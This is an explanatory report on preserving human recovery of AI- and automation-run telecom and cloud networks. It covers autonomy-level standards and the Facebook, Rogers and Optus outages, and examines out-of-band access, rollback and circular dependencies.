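# Keeping Humans Able to Recover Critical Networks That AI Operates

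## How networks are run and what human recovery requires

Telecom operators and cloud companies run their networks largely through software, and they have begun to hand parts of that work to AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that plan and take actions through tools. Human recovery means people restoring a network after such software has broken it or failed to repair it. If the software makes a change and the network stops carrying traffic, the engineers on call may be unable to log in to the equipment because their own connection ran over the failed network. They may get in but be unable to tell what state the software has left the network in. Or they may understand the fault but have no earlier working configuration to restore. Any of these problems can turn a short fault into a long outage, and an outage on a national network also stops emergency calls and card payments.

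### Routers and the ways to reach them

A router is a computer that receives data in small packets and passes each one to the next device on the way to its destination. The data plane forwards the packets, for example by sending a packet addressed to Lyon out through port 7. The control plane is the software that selects port 7 as the route to Lyon, and selects another port if the cable on that port breaks. The two can fail separately, so a router with a faulty control plane may keep forwarding packets at full speed in the wrong direction.

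Staff and software also have to reach the router itself to inspect it and change its settings. The connections they use make up the management network. An operator can save money by running this network over the same cables and routers that carry customers' traffic, which works until those routers fail and the management network goes down with them. Out-of-band access gives engineers a way in that does not depend on the network the equipment carries, such as a modem that plugs into the router's maintenance port and connects through another company's mobile network.

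Large outages have repeatedly involved two systems that the whole internet shares, the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) and the Domain Name System (DNS). Networks use BGP to tell each other which addresses they can reach. For example, a hospital's internet provider announces that it can reach the hospital's addresses, which begin with 203.0.113, and other networks send the hospital's traffic to that provider. If the provider withdraws the announcement, the traffic stops, even though the hospital's servers are still running. DNS turns names into network addresses, so a browser that asks for www.example.org gets back 203.0.113.10. Engineers also use DNS to find their repair tools, so when it fails they may be unable to find the tools they need to fix it.

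### Access, skill and rollback

To recover a network, people need access to the equipment, the skill to run it by hand, and a way to roll back to an earlier configuration known to work.

Engineers with reliable access have an out-of-band path to every important site, logins that the equipment can check without consulting a central server, and break-glass access (emergency permission to bypass normal controls, logged and reviewed afterwards). Automation can remove all of this because it can change so many devices at once. An engineer who mistypes a filtering rule on one router locks herself out of that router, but software can apply the same rule to four thousand routers in a minute and lock everyone out of all of them. Automation can also remove access by creating a circular dependency, where a repair tool needs the system it is meant to repair. This happens unintentionally when a team moves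 the login service, or the store of emergency passwords, onto the same automated platform as everything else.

Skill is harder to inspect than equipment such as a modem. A skilled team includes people who have configured the kind of router the network uses by hand in recent months, who can read its condition from its own command line when the dashboards are blank, and who have rehearsed a rebuild with the automation switched off. Automation erodes these skills because it fixes the routine faults that engineers would otherwise practice on, leaving them only the rare faults that the software could not fix.

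A working rollback requires copies of earlier configurations that are stored where the failure can't reach them and that someone has tested by restoring. Many devices also have a timed rollback, which automatically undoes a change unless someone confirms it within a set time. If the change cuts off the engineer who made it, she can't confirm it, and the old settings return. Automation can undo a rollback if it keeps running during the repair. When an engineer loads yesterday's configuration, the software detects that it differs from the target and changes it back. Someone therefore has to know how to stop the automation before restoring anything. Rollback is also harder with intent-based networking, in which software works out the configuration from a stated result, because no person may ever have written down or read the earlier settings.

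None of these can replace another. An expert who cannot reach the router cannot repair it, and a backup is useless if nobody can load it. Timed rollback comes closest to being an exception because it works with nobody present, but it covers only the changes that someone thought to make with a timer.

### From scripts to AI agents

Suppose a link between two cities fills up every evening. With a script, an engineer sees the congestion and starts a fixed list of commands that moves some traffic to another route. With a closed loop, software measures the link, compares the reading with a target and moves the traffic without an engineer's approval. The engineer has already decided what counts as too full and what should happen then. TM Forum, an association of telecom companies and their suppliers, treats such rule-based work as automation in its *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) and reserves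 the word autonomy for systems that make independent decisions.

*Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from the mobile operator alliance NGMN, points out that when a problem falls outside fixed rules, staff have to reassess the situation, alter the workflow or write new scripts. NGMN counts this work as a cost, and commercially it is one, but it also helps recovery by keeping people in regular contact with the network's odd behaviour.

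An AI agent is meant to handle such cases itself. As NGMN defines it, an agent takes in alarms, trouble tickets, network maps and other data, reasons about them, recommends or takes action, and adapts over time. An operator might give it a lasting instruction, such as keeping delay at 15 milliseconds, and the agent would set its own short-lived goals to meet it, changing them as conditions change. It might conclude that the link is congested because a failing cable elsewhere is pushing traffic onto it, not because of the evening peak. NGMN also describes arrangements in which a supervising agent directs specialist agents for the radio network, the core and the long-distance links, and settles conflicts between them. It expects agents to complement the older automation, using existing scripts, controllers and closed loops as tools. That automation therefore stays in place, along with any circular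 dependencies it contains.

### Who decides, who acts and who is the fallback

The telecom industry measures how far this handover has gone on a scale from 0 to 5. Boasman-Patel, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Networks*, the TM Forum white paper that set out the scale, divided the running of a network into five kinds of work and assigned each to people, to systems or to both:

| Level | Carrying out changes | Noticing what is happening | Analysing it | Deciding | Setting the aim |
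|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | people | people | people | people | people |
| 1, assisted | both | people | people | people | people |
| 2, partial | system | both | people | people | people |
| 3, conditional | system | system | both | both | people |
| 4, high | system | system | system | system | both |
| 5, full | system | system | system | system | system |

The table has no row for who takes over when the system fails. At Level 2, people decide and the system acts, so the fallback is almost certainly the people who make every decision, since they are already at work on the network. At Level 3, people and the system share the decisions and the system carries them out. The fallback is still human, because TM Forum describes Level 3 as a stage at which machines help people decide and still rely on their oversight. At Level 4, the system both decides and acts, and people only help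 set the aim, so it is unclear who would take over.

That gap is curious because the scale is modelled on the levels for self-driving cars, as Telecoms Tech News (2026) notes, and the driving levels do assign the fallback. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take the wheel, while at Level 4 the car has to bring itself to safety. A car can do that by pulling over and stopping, but for a national network, stopping is the harm that recovery is supposed to end.

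In practice, the fallback at Level 4 is still a person. The Australian operator NBN Co, working with Ericsson, earned a Level 4 validation in June 2026 for one job, managing the weather effect that bends radio signals and degrades its fixed wireless service. An AI agent predicts the degradation, isolates its cause and carries out a fix, with automatic rollback. It needs no human intervention "in the standard operational flow", but somebody has to step in outside that flow. Telecoms Tech News also cites research by the firm TeckNexus, which follows 50 operators and found none that had removed the human reviewer from the handling of exceptions. The Level 4 definition does not require that this person can reach the equipment, has practised on it lately, or has something to restore.

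3GPP, the body that writes the technical specifications for mobile networks, comes closer to an answer. In its *Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (2022), a note to the parallel table gives a human-reviewed decision the highest authority at every level if it conflicts with one the system generated. This settles whose decision counts, but it doesn't provide a way to deliver that decision to a router that has stopped responding. In 3GPP's *Generic autonomous network level*, the system at Level 2 recognises a fault, narrows down its location and carries out the repair that people have worked out and chosen. By Level 4 the system predicts faults, finds their root causes and generates the corrective action without human intervention, though people can still specify the control information that governs how it handles their aims. At Level 5 human supervision of those actions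 becomes optional.

Expected repair times affect how much practice engineers get. Boasman-Patel and colleagues envisaged repairs taking weeks at Level 0, hours at Level 2 and seconds at Level 4. Their entry for Level 5 reads "Services never fail". These were aspirations, unsupported by measurements. But engineers on a network that met the Level 4 figure would go months with almost nothing to repair before they were badly needed.

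A level number is easy to overinterpret. Each validation covers one job in one part of a network, so an operator can hold several validations and still be at Level 2 or 3 overall, where NGMN places most operators today. The number also doesn't show whether AI is involved. The 2019 white paper had Level 2 running on AI models, while TM Forum's 2024 wording has it running on fixed rules. Operators also overstate their own levels. An executive at the software supplier Blue Planet said in Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026) that one extremely large North American carrier privately puts itself between Levels 1 and 2. Blue Planet sells automation, so it has an interest in portraying operators as behind, but the remark fits the general picture.

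### What kind of evidence exists

As of early December 2026 there appears to be no public case in which an AI operator shut people out of a national network.

The closest candidate for a network failure caused by AI was the one that halted departures across the United States on 13 November 2026. Instability spread through 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, according to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept flights on the ground for more than four hours. The agency had recently introduced an AI system called SMART, which people suspected that same evening. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, reports that the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said SMART gives recommendations to controllers and has no connection to STARS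 or ERAM, the systems they use to track aircraft.

L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the FAA's network, later blamed two incompatible types of router and said that switching one circuit from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse. Messages flooded the network and overwhelmed it. HPE, the supplier, says that the device L3Harris installed did what its configuration required, and that the router now awaiting a software change is not an HPE product (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). Neither company describes an AI operator or engineers who could not get access. Controllers did report intermittent signals that at times affected both their primary and backup lines (Funk, 2026, *FAA leader to face Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide*). This matters for access because a second path is of little use if the same flood of messages can reach it.

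Banks, an airline and Microsoft's email service had outages within days of the ground stop, and many people online blamed AI agents. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, found that most of the incidents had been attributed to software patching and otherwise seemed unrelated. AI may still have contributed indirectly. Models now find security flaws faster than staff can test the repairs, and a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, that botched patches caused the bank outages and the failure of an internal communications system at the National Security Agency, but JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug. If the patching account is right, AI increased the number of changes people made in a hurry but did not operate any of the networks. Forlini adds that responsibility is hard to divide because it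 is unclear what information the AI tools gave the people who approved the fixes.

The lack of a lockout case is weak evidence of safety, because few operators have yet given an agent enough authority to cause one, and a company that suffered one might not disclose it. Most evidence about losing and regaining control of a network comes from failures of conventional automation, recorded in regulators' inquiries and in postmortems, which are written accounts of an outage, its causes and the planned repairs. Engineering standards, experiments on manual skill and early trials of repair agents add to this evidence. Postmortems are biased because companies often write them about themselves. They also cover only failures, so they don't show how often similar work succeeds. L3Harris, for example, says it has completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disturbing air traffic.

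Even so, engineers can lose access to an AI-run network for the same reasons as in the old failures, because getting back in depends on how the network is wired and what their tools rely on. If a change withdraws the routes that the management network uses, engineers lose their connection whether a colleague, a script or an agent made the change. Since agents will work largely through existing controllers and scripts, they can cause the same failures. Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the November outages were cascading failures, a decades-old phenomenon.

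The inference from conventional outages is weaker on how a failure begins and unfolds. Engineers can usually read a script line by line after a failure and rerun it on a test network, but an agent may choose differently the second time, and its reasons may be hard to reconstruct. Gabriele Di Piazza of Blue Planet argued to Fierce Network that operators could validate earlier machine-learning systems over time, but that generative systems can invent facts or compound their own errors, so operators have to build trust from the beginning again. Agents that work across several parts of a network could also spread a mistake further than a closed loop confined to one part. Rollback becomes less certain too. If an agent adapts as it runs, restoring the routers' old settings does not restore the agent's old behaviour, and it may make the same change again. Conventional outages cannot show how often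 any of this will happen, or how often an agent would have repaired the fault before an engineer responded.

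## The Facebook outage of October 2021, when emergency access failed too

On 4 October 2021 Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline worldwide for about six hours. Conventional automation, not an AI agent, brought the network down, and out-of-band access also failed. *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage*, a short post published the next day by Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's vice president of infrastructure, is still the main source on the cause.

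### From one command to a global outage

Facebook's backbone is the private network of cables and routers that links its data centres to each other and to smaller sites that connect to the rest of the internet. Staff often take part of it out of service to repair a fibre or update a router. During one of these jobs, a command meant to assess how much backbone capacity was available took down every backbone connection. Draining a router means moving its traffic elsewhere before work starts, which is harmless as long as another router can take it. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta later that month, says the operation drained all the backbone routers at once (Meta, 2023).

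Facebook had an audit tool that was supposed to stop such commands, but a bug let this one through. The company has published neither the command nor the bug. *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the company said it had nothing to add. A year later, Francois Richard of Meta gave a talk at SREcon, a conference for site reliability engineers. The official abstract, Richard (2022), *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, is brief, but an attendee's notes, *SREcon EMEA 2022* (2022), record that the engineer who had run the capacity check came forward early to say it might be the cause. The audience also asked why the checker had been set to fail open, which means it lets commands through when it malfunctions. A checker that fails closed would have blocked the command, but it might also block the commands needed for a repair, so neither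 setting is safe on its own.

Fred Cohen, a security researcher, told *Communications of the ACM*, "No single act should have this level of consequence." One remedy is a second limit that works even if the first check misses the danger. *Backbone Change Management* (Subraveti, 2025) describes a large backbone where the scheduling software caps how many operations can run within a group of devices and simulates whether the remaining capacity exceeds demand. That network carries out more than a million operations a year, and humans are involved in under 0.5% of them.

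At Facebook, a second piece of automation made the damage worse. The smaller sites also answered DNS queries, and they used BGP to announce the addresses of their DNS servers. If a site could not reach the data centres, its software marked it unhealthy and withdrew the announcement. This makes sense when only one site has a problem, because the others can answer instead. But with the backbone down, every site withdrew its announcement, so nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they were still running.

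Outside measurements support this order of events. ThousandEyes' *Facebook outage analysis* found errors around the world before DNS failed, as one would expect if the backbone went first. In *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, Martinho and Strickx of the network company Cloudflare report a burst of routing changes at about 15:40 UTC. The name facebook.com stopped resolving at around 15:50 and came back at 21:20. ThousandEyes put the outage at more than seven hours because it counted until 22:45, when the services themselves had recovered. Apps and users kept retrying during the outage, so DNS servers elsewhere received about 30 times the usual number of queries.

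### Why engineers had to travel

The engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network, and out-of-band access was down too. Without DNS, many of the tools they would have used to investigate no longer worked. Meta says responders could not open any internal system, including monitoring. An AI agent hosted in those data centres would probably have been in the same position, since it would have needed the same connections and tools, though the outage did not test this.

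Facebook therefore sent people to the buildings. The repair took time because the company had made the sites hard to enter and the routers hard to modify, even in person. Staff had to activate secure access procedures before they could confirm the fault and restore the backbone. NZ Herald reported that a small team went to the data centre in Santa Clara, California, to try a "manual reset", and that some employees' badges no longer opened office doors. Facebook's post mentions only deliberate security measures, but according to the SREcon notes, the data centres' door controls failed because they could not contact the central network. If so, some of the delay came from an ordinary circular dependency.

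Facebook has never explained in writing why the out-of-band access failed. Network operators tried to work it out in *Facebook post-mortems* (2021), a discussion on the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list, though none claimed inside knowledge. Hauke Lampe guessed that Facebook had out-of-band connections to only a few routers in each data centre, because a separate connection to the switch in every rack would have cost too much. If the error had removed the routes to the racks, reaching those few routers would not have helped much. Hank Nussbacher and Tom Beecher objected that a connection is not out-of-band if it depends on Facebook's own routes.

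After reading Facebook's post, Nussbacher asked whether the loss of DNS had broken the out-of-band network. Mark Tinka replied that his own company distributes its DNS routes through a lower-level internal protocol so that engineers can still look up names when BGP fails, but he was not sure this would have saved Facebook. Matthew Petach offered an openly hypothetical explanation involving certificates, the digital credentials that laptops and door readers use to prove their identity. In his scenario, the switches cannot reach the servers that validate certificates, so they treat every laptop as a guest with no access to the out-of-band network. The door readers stop working for the same reason.

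The SREcon notes support Nussbacher's suspicion. They say that the out-of-band system depended on certain domain names, which disappeared with the DNS servers. The notes are a second-hand summary of a talk, but they give the most specific explanation on record. That explanation also suggests an inexpensive remedy, which is to host the DNS for an out-of-band network outside the company's own infrastructure. *Out-of-Band network design for service provider networks* (2024), from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, recommends this and cites the outage as the reason. Joe Maimon had pointed out on the mailing list that the internal names at stake include those for repair tools, door controls and stored configurations as well as routers.

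### The arithmetic of shared failure

A backup path is valuable because it is unlikely to fail at the same time as the main one. Suppose, using invented figures rather than Facebook's, that the main path to a router is unavailable 0.1% of the time and the out-of-band path 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons. Both are then down 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 of the time, which locks engineers out for about 5 minutes a year.

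Now suppose that both paths also need the same DNS service, which fails 0.05% of the time. Engineers are locked out whenever DNS fails, and also when DNS works but both paths happen to be down:

0.0005 + (0.9995 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.00051

That comes to about 4.5 hours a year, roughly fifty times as long. Adding a third path won't help much if it needs DNS too. If the third path is also down 1% of the time for its own reasons, the 5 minutes shrink to about 3 seconds, but the 4.4 hours caused by DNS remain.

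Routine tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. An engineer who tried the backup at random moments would find it down about 1.05% of the time, against 1% without the shared dependency, which is too small a difference to notice. But when the main path is down, the backup is also down about 34% of the time. The only informative test is to try the backup with the main network, and everything that runs on it, switched off.

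### The restart, and what Meta changed

Even with the backbone repaired, Facebook feared that a sudden return of traffic could overload everything from electrical systems to caches, which hold copies of frequently used data. Power use in individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts. According to the SREcon notes, the caches had also gone cold during the long outage, which added to the load of the restart. Facebook brought services back gradually, drawing on experience from its "storm" drills, in which staff take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. The drills are part of a disaster programme that dates back to Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Engineers also had switches, introduced during the COVID pandemic, that reduced the load across many systems at once.

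The drills had covered the restart well but hardly covered the loss of access, because none had simulated losing the entire backbone. During the recovery, tens of thousands of engineers and thousands of returning systems queried the monitoring systems at once. Some monitoring systems received four to ten times their usual daily peak and ran poorly for several hours, just as engineers needed them to see whether the recovery was working.

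Meta considered hosting a second monitoring system with an outside company but decided against it. Moving everything would have cost too much, and staff would have been slow to use a smaller copy in a crisis because its screens and functions would have been unfamiliar. That is a fair objection, and it shows that making a backup system independent of the main network can leave staff less skilled at using it.

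Meta has worked harder on finding hidden dependencies. Seven months after the outage, Meta (2022) described BellJar, a test environment that starts with nearly everything broken, including DNS and configuration services. A team lists the few services its system needs in order to recover, BellJar makes only those available, and the team tests whether its recovery steps work. Teams can repeat the test with every new software version. The tests revealed unexpected dependencies, including authorisation checks that had made emergency tools depend on Meta's web front end. Tools throughout the system also depended on DNS, and Meta began changing its tools to accept numerical addresses.

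A Meta team now provides management, out-of-band and disaster-recovery connections to every rack in every data centre, according to *PON in the Datacenter* (Joseph, 2025). Lampe had guessed that such coverage would be too expensive. Joseph's slides don't date this coverage, so they don't show whether Lampe was right about 2021.

Some of this work was tested in March 2025, in what Meta describes as a major outage avoided. Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) explain in *(Almost) Fail & Tell* that a faulty update made a scheduler, the software that assigns programs to machines, shut down programs that should have kept running, including a data store that the scheduler itself needed. The scheduler stopped, and engineers could not undo the update in the normal way because that required the scheduler. They moved users' traffic to other data centres, started a copy of the scheduler by hand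 with BellJar's emergency tools, disabled the faulty code, and then reversed the update.

The emergency tools worked, but the checks meant to catch the circular dependency had missed it. This makes it hard to accept the claim in Meta's *Lights out systems on validating instant power loss readiness* (2026) that its tests and recovery kit have ended the threat of circular dependencies. The same post describes tougher storm drills, in which staff cut the power to a large working region without preparing it first. The other regions keep running during these drills, so the drills do not reproduce the conditions of 2021.

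Drills that test machines also differ from drills that train people. About once a month, Meta tests how its monitoring systems handle the loss of a region, but automation schedules and runs the exercise without human help. Lopreiato and colleagues found that engineers rarely used the recovery tools because major outages were uncommon, and their team now holds regular, mandatory drills.

### Is tighter security worth slower recovery?

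Janardhan ended Facebook's post with a defence of the security that had slowed the engineers down. In his view, much better protection every day is worth a slower recovery from an event that should be rare. On those terms, hardening pays if

(reduction in the yearly chance of a serious break-in) × (cost of a break-in)

is greater than

(lockouts per year) × (extra hours of delay) × (cost per hour).

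Facebook published none of these figures. Communications of the ACM cites an estimate of about $60 million for the company's losses, or roughly $10 million an hour. If security adds two hours to each lockout and a lockout happens once in ten years, the delay costs an average of $2 million a year. If a serious break-in would cost $500 million, hardening offsets that cost by lowering the yearly chance of a break-in by 0.4 percentage points. Good physical and system security could plausibly do that. Johnny Young, a security expert formerly at IBM, told Communications of the ACM that an intruder with control of the routers could also cause the same outage on purpose. Based on Facebook's own accounts, the argument for hardening looks sound.

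This depends heavily on lockouts staying rare, though. At one lockout a year, the delay costs $20 million, and hardening has to prevent ten times as much harm. Automation matters because it increases the number of changes. On a network with a million changes a year, like Subraveti's, a one-in-a-million chance of a lockout per change means one lockout a year on average. If AI agents made still more changes, each change would need a proportionally lower chance of causing a lockout to keep the rate the same.

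The $60 million estimate for Facebook also leaves out other people's losses, such as the disruption to groups that relied on WhatsApp. Doug Madory of the network monitoring company Kentik told Communications of the ACM that when his family lived in Spain, his sons' school and sports teams communicated entirely over WhatsApp.

A bigger weakness is that Janardhan treats the hardening as a single package. Guards and tamper-resistant routers slow down intruders as well as staff, so they involve a real tradeoff between security and fast recovery. But an out-of-band login that depends on a public domain name, or a badge reader that needs the central network, delays recovery during an outage and adds little security. Meta could remove such dependencies and keep nearly all of its security.

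Even then, operators would still have to trade some security for emergency access. Petach recommended a separate emergency network that works without DNS or certificate checks, a printed list of critical addresses, and a local emergency account on every router. He also warned that an attacker would target those accounts first. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how much harm an hour of outage does. For a telecom operator such as Canada's Rogers, which had a national outage in 2022, that harm includes emergency calls that do not connect.

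## The Rogers and Optus outages, when operators lost contact with their own routers

On 8 July 2022 Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecom operators, lost its mobile, home phone and internet services nationwide. The outage cut off more than 12 million customers and lasted about 26 hours, though some got service back sooner. Sixteen months later Optus, Australia's second-largest operator, lost its national network for about 12 hours. In both cases engineers could not log in to the routers they needed to repair and had to travel to them.

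Nothing on the public record suggests that an AI agent took part in either outage. At Rogers, staff made the damaging change, but an algorithm had already determined how much checking it needed. The fullest account is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a consultants' review for the Canadian telecom regulator.

### The deleted filter

Rogers ran all its traffic, mobile and fixed, through one set of core routers. Distribution routers, from a different manufacturer, sat between the core and the networks that reach customers. They learned routes to the rest of the internet through BGP. Rogers used another protocol, Open Shortest Path First (OSPF), to share routes inside its own network. OSPF gives many routers the same map of the network, so each extra route takes up memory and processing power on all of them. It works well for an operator's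 internal routes but can't handle the hundreds of thousands of routes on the internet, so a filter on the distribution routers kept those routes out of OSPF.

Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade of its core. At 4:43 a.m., staff deleted the filter from the first distribution router, partly to tidy up its configuration and partly so that the addresses of some DNS servers could pass directly into OSPF. Without the filter, the router's standard settings let the internet's routes through as well. Core equipment began failing within two minutes, and by 4:58 the routes had overwhelmed every core router. The change was small; Rogers told regulators in a letter quoted by The Stack that it affected three distribution routers.

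The core routers could have survived if Rogers had limited how many routes each would accept. Rogers also had not limited how many BGP routes the distribution routers could pass into OSPF. Operators have for years made mistakes that flood routers with routes, and both limits are standard precautions against them. Xona calls the lack of these limits an oversight.

Xona also concludes that a design flaw did not cause the outage, since many large operators run mobile and fixed services on one core. That conclusion is reasonable for the crash itself but less convincing for the 26 hours that followed, because Rogers had also designed its management network to depend on the core.

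### How the engineers lost access and contact

When the core failed, the management network failed with it, and staff working remotely could no longer log in to any equipment. The network operations centre, from which Rogers monitors and controls the network, had no backup connection through another company, and neither did other critical sites. Rogers had to send people to the affected routers. Staff reached the operations centre 2 hours and 7 minutes after the filter was removed.

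Rogers staff also had trouble talking to each other, because most of them used Rogers for their mobile phones and home internet. An incident manager opened a conference call after 47 minutes, but many of the people needed on it could not be reached. Rogers had only a few SIM cards from rival operators, and it began sending more to its remote sites almost five hours into the outage. At 6:00 its chief technology officer had warned his counterparts at Bell and Telus, the other two big Canadian operators, of possible cyberattacks, so Rogers evidently had little idea yet that it had caused the outage itself.

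Finding the cause took about 14 hours. At first the engineers did not have the crashed routers' error logs, which they would normally have read remotely. The manufacturers' specialists were not actively involved in the early stages. They might have recognised the problem sooner, because the two makes of router differ in their commands and in some default behaviour, and an engineer who knows one well may misread the other. Xona rejects the idea that the two makes were incompatible.

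Diagnosis took up more than half of the outage. Once the engineers understood the fault, they restored the first customers in less than two hours. The rest took until morning because Rogers let phones back on gradually. If millions of phones try to register at once, they can overload a mobile network that has only just recovered. Rogers had learned this from an outage in April 2021, and Xona credits it with handling that part of the recovery well.

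### Which change to undo

Rollback should have been a quick fix, but Rogers had made several changes during the same overnight maintenance window. The incident team narrowed the possible causes to two change tickets, the records that describe and authorise a change. Rogers had closed one as "Completed – No Issues" before beginning the other. The engineers first focused on the core routers, which had crashed, and paid too little attention to the distribution routers that had flooded them.

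The timing alone should have been enough to identify the right ticket, because the core began to fail within two minutes of the deletion. But engineers can only make that connection if they have reliable, timestamped lists of changes and failures that they can read while the network is down.

Choosing which change to undo quickly gets harder as the list of changes grows. Suppose engineers made eight changes overnight, each equally likely to be the cause. Undoing one at a time and testing the network after each would take 4.5 attempts on average, while undoing half of the remaining possible causes before each test would take three rounds. A round may take minutes with remote access, but it may take hours if people have to be sent to several sites.

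Undoing all eight changes at once avoids having to choose among them. But it also discards seven good changes and creates a combination of settings that nobody has tested, in which something may depend on a change that was just undone. That risk may well be worth taking for an operator with no service at all, but it is harder to justify when only part of the network has failed.

The test after each attempt can also mislead, because a crashed router doesn't necessarily recover when the cause of the crash goes away. If engineers had put the Rogers filter back while the core routers were still down, customers would have seen no improvement, and the engineers might have ruled out the correct ticket. If they had instead restarted the core routers without restoring the filter, the flood would presumably have crashed them again.

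Automation makes the list of changes much longer. The backbone Subraveti describes, with a million operations a year, starts about 115 in an average hour. Even the halving method would need seven rounds to search one hour's changes. AI agents that adjust a network continuously would add more, and some might record their goal without clearly listing the settings they altered. Xona advises operators to limit the number of changes in each maintenance window, but that gives up some of the speed companies want from automation.

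A timed rollback would not have required anyone to choose, because each router would have undone its own change. Rogers had not configured it on either kind of router. Xona is unsure whether it would have helped on the distribution routers. An engineer who saw no immediate problem might have cancelled the rollback by confirming the change before the core failed. Even if the rollback had restored the filter, someone might still have had to restart the core.

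### How the sixth phase came to be rated "Low"

Rogers rated the risk of each change with an algorithm that counted earlier successes in the change's favour. It rated the first phase of the upgrade "High" and later ones "Medium". By the sixth phase, earlier successes had lowered the rating to "Low", so staff did not have to give the change extra scrutiny, get higher-level approval or test it in a laboratory. Industry practice calls for all three when an operator alters the filters that control which routes enter its core.

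The earlier phases were different pieces of work, so their success showed little about what would happen when the filter disappeared. Five successes would have been weak evidence even if the phases had been identical. A type of change that fails one time in a hundred will get through five attempts without trouble 95% of the time:

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95

A type that fails one time in ten will do so 59% of the time:

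0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Five successes are therefore only about 1.6 times as likely (0.95 / 0.59) with the safer type as with the riskier one. Someone who had serious doubts about the upgrade at the start should still have had most of them at phase six.

The rating also did not separate the chance that a change would fail from the harm a failure would do. A run of successes can lower the estimated chance of failure, but the core network remains just as important. A change that might disconnect 12 million customers needs a laboratory test even if its chance of failure is one in a hundred.

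Past success deserves some weight. If an operator installs the same software on 500 similar routers, the first hundred installations are good evidence about the next hundred, and gradual rollouts depend on this. But it is a mistake to extend the same trust to a new kind of change. Designers of trust scores that give AI agents more freedom as their successes accumulate will face this problem too, because an agent that has made hundreds of good repairs may next face a kind it has never done.

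Rogers has since replaced the algorithm with one that would have rated the deletion "High" because deleting the filter belongs to a restricted class of changes that need a stricter audit and senior technical approval. Xona considers the new algorithm an improvement but calls it complex and says that only use will show how good it is. Under the new system, a laboratory test can lower a change's rating, so the rating depends partly on how closely the laboratory resembles the real network.

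### What Rogers repaired, and the advice to other operators

Rogers set route limits on its core and distribution routers, which should prevent a repeat of this particular failure. It built a separate management network with its own core, and at some locations it added out-of-band connections from other providers to equipment maintenance ports. It also gave its operations centre and other critical sites internet connections from outside companies, and gave everyone on its incident response and crisis teams a SIM card from another operator.

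Rogers also decided to give its mobile network its own core, at a cost of $261 million, so that one mistake would be less likely to stop both mobile and fixed services. This work was unfinished when Xona wrote its report. Rogers announced about $11 billion of network investment over three years as well, but Xona found most of it largely unrelated to the outage. The measures that would have helped engineers most on the day, such as SIM cards and a second connection to the operations centre, must have cost a tiny fraction of that.

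Rollback has improved less. Rogers' core routers now automatically roll back failed changes, but according to Xona, automatic rollback for when engineers lose access to the equipment is still "under investigation".

Rogers had held emergency drills before the outage, but they had not revealed that staff would be unable to phone each other or that the operations centre had only one way to connect. Afterwards, Rogers ran tabletop drills, in which people talk through an imagined outage. Xona wants more realistic drills. A tabletop drill is unlikely to expose a communications problem because the participants can already hear each other.

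Xona recommends many of the same measures to other operators, including route limits, a physically and logically separate management network, and backup connections and SIM cards from other companies. It also recommends that several departments and, for core equipment, the manufacturer take part in audits of important changes. It suggests using satellites for out-of-band access and assigning someone who is not also trying to fix the network to notify emergency services.

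Xona is more cautious about automation. It supports Rogers's decision to automate parts of its change process to reduce manual errors, but advises the company to keep auditing the new tools, because a fault in them or poor data could cause an outage. It gives operators in general similar advice, and says that their use of AI raises questions about the data and knowledge the systems use to make decisions.

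### Optus, where the safety limits disconnected the network

Rogers' core network failed because its routers had no limit on the number of routes they would accept. Optus's routers had such limits, and reaching them shut down the network.

*The Optus network outage*, the report of the Australian Senate committee that investigated the failure, describes how about 10.2 million subscribers lost service on 8 November 2023. Early that morning, Singtel, the parent company of Optus, was upgrading software at its internet exchange, where networks connect to pass traffic to each other, so Optus received its routing information through a different Singtel router. Many more routes than usual spread through the Optus network. At 4:05 a.m. they pushed about 90 Optus routers past a preset limit, and those routers disconnected themselves from the core to avoid being overloaded.

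The routers were provider edge routers, which connect customers' services to the core. Optus said in its submission, reported in iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings*, that the limits were defaults set by the manufacturer, Cisco. Cisco said its routers had performed as configured. Optus's chief executive, Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, told the Senate that her team had not known about the failsafe.

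This failsafe makes sense for a single router, because the others can take over while it recovers. But 90 routers with the same limit, all receiving the same routes, will disconnect together. Facebook's DNS sites failed in a similar way when each one withdrew its own address. Optus had several layers of backup, including duplicate equipment within each exchange and the ability to move mobile traffic across the country, but they all relied on the edge routers.

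The two outages complicate the advice to install route limits, because an operator also has to decide what happens when a router reaches its limit. The router might disconnect, send an alarm, or refuse the extra routes and keep the ones it has. It also helps to stop a flood of routes at the border with other companies' networks, before it reaches 90 routers at once. Optus did this after its outage by changing the settings of its gateway routers so that large changes in routing information would no longer spread inward, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*.

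### Six theories and fourteen sites

Optus engineers spent about six hours investigating six possible explanations, including a cyberattack, a fault in the system that authenticates users, and trouble at an outside supplier. They also reasonably suspected work that Optus had done overnight, but rolling it back didn't help because the trigger was on another company's network.

Logs and alerts from the equipment helped by showing that the number of BGP routes had exceeded a threshold. At 10:21, the engineers found that resetting the routing connections restored service. About 150 engineers and technicians worked directly on the problem, supported by another 250 staff and five suppliers.

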